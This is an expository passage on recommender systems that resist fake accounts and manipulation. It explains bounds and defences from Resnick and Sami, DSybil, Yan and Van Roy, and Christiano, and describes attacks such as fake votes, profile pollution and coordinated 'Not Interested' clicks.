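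The logarithm arises because each helpful rating multiplies a newcomer's credit, by nearly 1.5 in the example. If the company wants to limit 5,000 fake accounts to the same total damage as 500, each newcomer must start with a tenth of the credit, and an honest one needs 19 helpful ratings instead of 13. For 50,000 fake accounts, an honest newcomer needs 25. Each tenfold increase in fake accounts means that an honest newcomer needs about six more ratings.

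A cleverer algorithm might avoid this cost, but Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that none can reduce it by more than a constant factor. They call a system $(n,c)$-robust if an attacker with up to $n$ fake accounts can't do more than $c$ of immediate damage in total. Any such system must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of

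$$\log\frac{n}{c}$$

from each honest rater.

The proof uses attackers who know nothing and rate at random. A random rater will sometimes be right several times in a row, and until there are enough ratings to rule out luck, the system cannot tell that account from an informed newcomer's. If it gives weight to the newcomer's early ratings, it must also give weight to those of the lucky guesser, who may be wrong about the next item.

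A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose an honest rater is always right about whether Ana will like a film, and each of $n$ fake accounts tosses a coin. After $k$ films, about $n/2^k$ of the fake accounts will also have a perfect record. If each account that the system trusts can do about one unit of damage, the company has to wait until

$$\frac{n}{2^k}\le c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\ge\log_2\frac{n}{c}.$$

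With a damage limit of 5, the system must wait for seven films if there are 500 fake accounts, and ten if there are 5,000. Real people are often wrong about what Ana will like, so they would need a longer record to distinguish themselves from accounts that rate by coin toss.

As $n$ grows without limit, so does $\log(n/c)$. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender that resists any number of fake accounts must discard everything that honest raters contribute. A company that relies only on ratings therefore has to assume some limit on how many fake accounts an attacker can make. Even with that limit, the recommender discards some of the information that honest newcomers provide, whether or not anyone ever attacks.

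### A defence against ten billion fake votes

Yu and colleagues say that DSybil can defend against an "unlimited number" of fake accounts over time, which seems to contradict this result. DSybil also builds trust from experience. It recommends items such as news stories or files, treats each one as simply good or bad, and reduces a user's trust in accounts that vote for things the user turns out to dislike. Unusually, it does not increase trust in any account when those the user already trusts are giving enough help with a choice, so a fake account can't build up trust by voting for stories that are obviously good.

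Yu and colleagues prove that the number of bad items a user consumes is at most of the order of

$$D\log M.$$

$M$ is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. $D$ is the smallest number of honest users whose votes together cover a large share, such as 60 per cent, of the good items. On sites like Digg, where users vote for news stories, a few enthusiasts cast a great many votes, so $D$ tends to be small.

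The guarantee depends on these enthusiasts, whereas Resnick and Sami's result covers the worst case for honest raters as well as for attackers, so the two are compatible. The harm in DSybil also still grows with $M$, although slowly. Going from a million fake votes per item to ten billion raises $\log M$ by only two-thirds. "Unlimited" means that new fake accounts can keep arriving, although only a finite number can vote on any one story.

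The service can keep $M$ finite by requiring each account to solve a computing puzzle that takes one minute a week. There are 10,080 minutes in a week, so a million hijacked computers could maintain about ten billion accounts. Yu and colleagues used a year of votes from Digg to estimate what would happen if that many fake accounts voted on every story, against an average of 1,239 honest votes. About 12 per cent of DSybil's recommendations would be bad, or 4 per cent for someone who had used it for a month before the attack began.

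Those numbers apply only to people who read many stories a day and tell the system which ones were good. Yu and colleagues say that DSybil cannot yet handle services like Netflix or Amazon, where people expect ratings on a finer scale. Someone who buys a washing machine every ten years would never build up the history of trust that DSybil needs.

### Letting bad predictions discredit their source

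Yan and Van Roy looked for algorithms in which manipulation wears off as a user rates more products. They call an algorithm linear if its model of what users are like is a weighted average of the models it would learn from each part of the data separately. If a fraction $r$ of the accounts are fake, the probability that the full model gives to a user's ratings $x$ is

$$Q(x)=(1-r)P(x)+rZ(x),$$

where $P$ is the model learned from honest accounts and $Z$ the one learned from fakes. Because $rZ(x)$ can't be negative, $Q(x)$ is at least $(1-r)P(x)$. Over the user's whole history, the fakes can therefore change the logarithm of the probability by at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ in the harmful direction. Spread over $m$ predictions, the average distortion is at most

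$$\frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The bound on distortion holds even if the attackers know the algorithm and all the honest data. Each wrong prediction shifts weight from $Z$ to $P$, which reduces the influence of the fake data.

In a nearest-neighbour system, a longer rating history does not always reduce the distortion. Yan and Van Roy construct an attack in which every honest account has a fake twin that copies its ratings and adds false ratings for every product the honest account has not rated. However many products a new user rates, a third of the nearest accounts are wrong about every second product, so the system predicts 2/3 where it should predict 1. The example is extreme, as half of the accounts are fake and all honest users have the same taste.

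They illustrate the bound with a system that gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no predictions right. If a tenth of the accounts are fake, they write, the system can stay right at least 75 per cent of the time by having each new user rate 21 products before it recommends anything. This is slightly too generous, because the bound covers the average of the first 22 predictions, and 21 of those come before the first recommendation. If the fake accounts copied honest users on the first 21 products and lied only about the 22nd, the new user's ratings would give the system no reason to trust them less, and they could still move that prediction by up to ten percentage points.

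Yan and Van Roy say they give no guarantee about any individual product. A small change in predicted score can greatly change a product's rank. If 50 films have predicted scores between 0.80 and 0.82, a rise of 0.02 can take a film from fiftieth place to first.

A test on Netflix data combined 4,000 real accounts with enough fake ones to make up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the total. The fakes promoted 250 of the 500 films. The two more robust algorithms stayed within the theoretical limit on distortion, while the nearest-neighbour system far exceeded it. For users with long histories, one of the robust algorithms was also the most accurate of the three on honest data, and the nearest-neighbour system was the least accurate.

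This is evidence that a system can be harder to fool without giving up accuracy. All three systems responded to their input, but the robust ones gave more weight to data that had predicted the user well. The comparison is limited because none of the three could compete with Netflix's own system at the time. The attack was also unlike most real ones, because it used far more fake accounts than a large service would expect and tried to promote half the catalogue.

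### When users seldom meet the same adviser twice

The Influence Limiter and DSybil both need repeated advice from the same accounts, but on a very large service, two users may have hardly any items in common. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a method for this case that can work through long chains of acquaintance. For example, Ana can benefit from Ben's experience if both have agreed with people who agreed with others.

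The system keeps a table of probabilities $P_{ab}$, one for every pair of users, or of a user and an item such as a restaurant. When someone proposes that $a$ and $b$ interact, the system approves with probability $P_{ab}$. All the entries start at 1, so at first it approves everything. After each interaction, a learning algorithm decides how strongly to join each pair ($J_{ab}$) or cut it apart ($C_{ab}$), and the new probability is

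$$P_{ab}'=(1-J_{ab}-C_{ab})P_{ab}+J_{ab}.$$

Christiano compares what a group of honest users gains with what it would have gained by interacting only with its own members. Over $k$ interactions per user, each dishonest user can reduce the group's total gain by an amount of the order of $k^{2/3}$ times the largest gain or loss possible in one interaction. Ignoring constants, that is about 22 units after 100 interactions and 464 after 10,000, so the loss per interaction falls from 0.22 to 0.05. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including small groups with unusual tastes.

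He also proves that no method can reduce the loss below the order of $\sqrt{k}$, for a reason similar to the one behind Resnick and Sami's bound. If each interaction gains or loses one unit at random, the total after 100 interactions typically varies by about ten units, so someone who has done ten units of damage is hard to distinguish from someone who has had bad luck.

Christiano says his limit on the damage from each fake account is weaker than those of Resnick and Sami and of Yu and colleagues. Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter keeps the damage below a fixed total however long the attack lasts, while in Christiano's method it keeps growing. The damage also grows in proportion to the number of fakes, so a million of them could still overwhelm a small honest group. His method only approves or rejects what users propose, so it can help someone decide whether to trust a restaurant they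 have found, but not find the best of 300.

### Evidence from outside the ratings

None of these guarantees uses everything a company knows about its users. The company may have verified a phone number, charged a credit card, delivered a parcel and recorded which device each account uses. Resnick and Sami's lower bound concerns what a system can learn from ratings, so a company with other evidence that users are real could trust some newcomers sooner. A newcomer who has bought and kept the product is much less likely to be one of 500 accounts run from a single machine.

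Yu and colleagues list the drawbacks of the usual checks. Asking for a passport or credit card frightens users away. Text-message codes fail if the attacker can buy cheap phone accounts. An attacker can copy the picture puzzles meant to prove a user is human onto another website, where unsuspecting visitors solve them. A fee would discourage the casual contributors a free service depends on. Yan and Van Roy consider using only purchases, which cost money to fake, but note that page views are far more common and can improve recommendations if the system uses them properly.

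How much a check helps depends on the defence it is used with. In the Influence Limiter example, a check that cut an attacker's accounts from 5,000 to 500 would save each honest newcomer six ratings. In Christiano's method, the same check would remove nine-tenths of the possible damage.

Identity checks also can't help when the account is real. An attacker can bribe customers for good reviews or break into their accounts, and these accounts have real names, real payment records and ordinary phones. In the profile pollution attack that Xing and colleagues carried out in 2013, the forged views came from the victim's own browser, and only the way the requests arose distinguished them from real ones. To catch such attacks, a company has to record how each action came about.

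Another gap in the Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami acknowledge, is that it counts only a rating's immediate effect on the next prediction. A false rating can also change how the system interprets later ratings, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for this. An attack that lowers the prediction for a good film may also go undetected, because Ana will probably never watch the film and so never show that the prediction was wrong.

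The limiter also uses Ana's ratings as its ground truth, but the prediction she sees can shift those ratings, as it did for the people in Cosley and colleagues' experiment. If a fake account raises the prediction for a mediocre film and Ana rates the film higher as a result, the system gives the account credit for helping. The attacker can then use that credit to influence the prediction for the next film.

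Some recent designs use "Not Interested" clicks to keep the share of unwanted content in a feed below a guaranteed limit. They depend on users clicking honestly. A group that wanted to suppress a news channel could click the button on all its videos, and to the company this would look the same as many people being tired of the channel. If the company ignored those clicks, it would also ignore clicks from people who really were tired of it.
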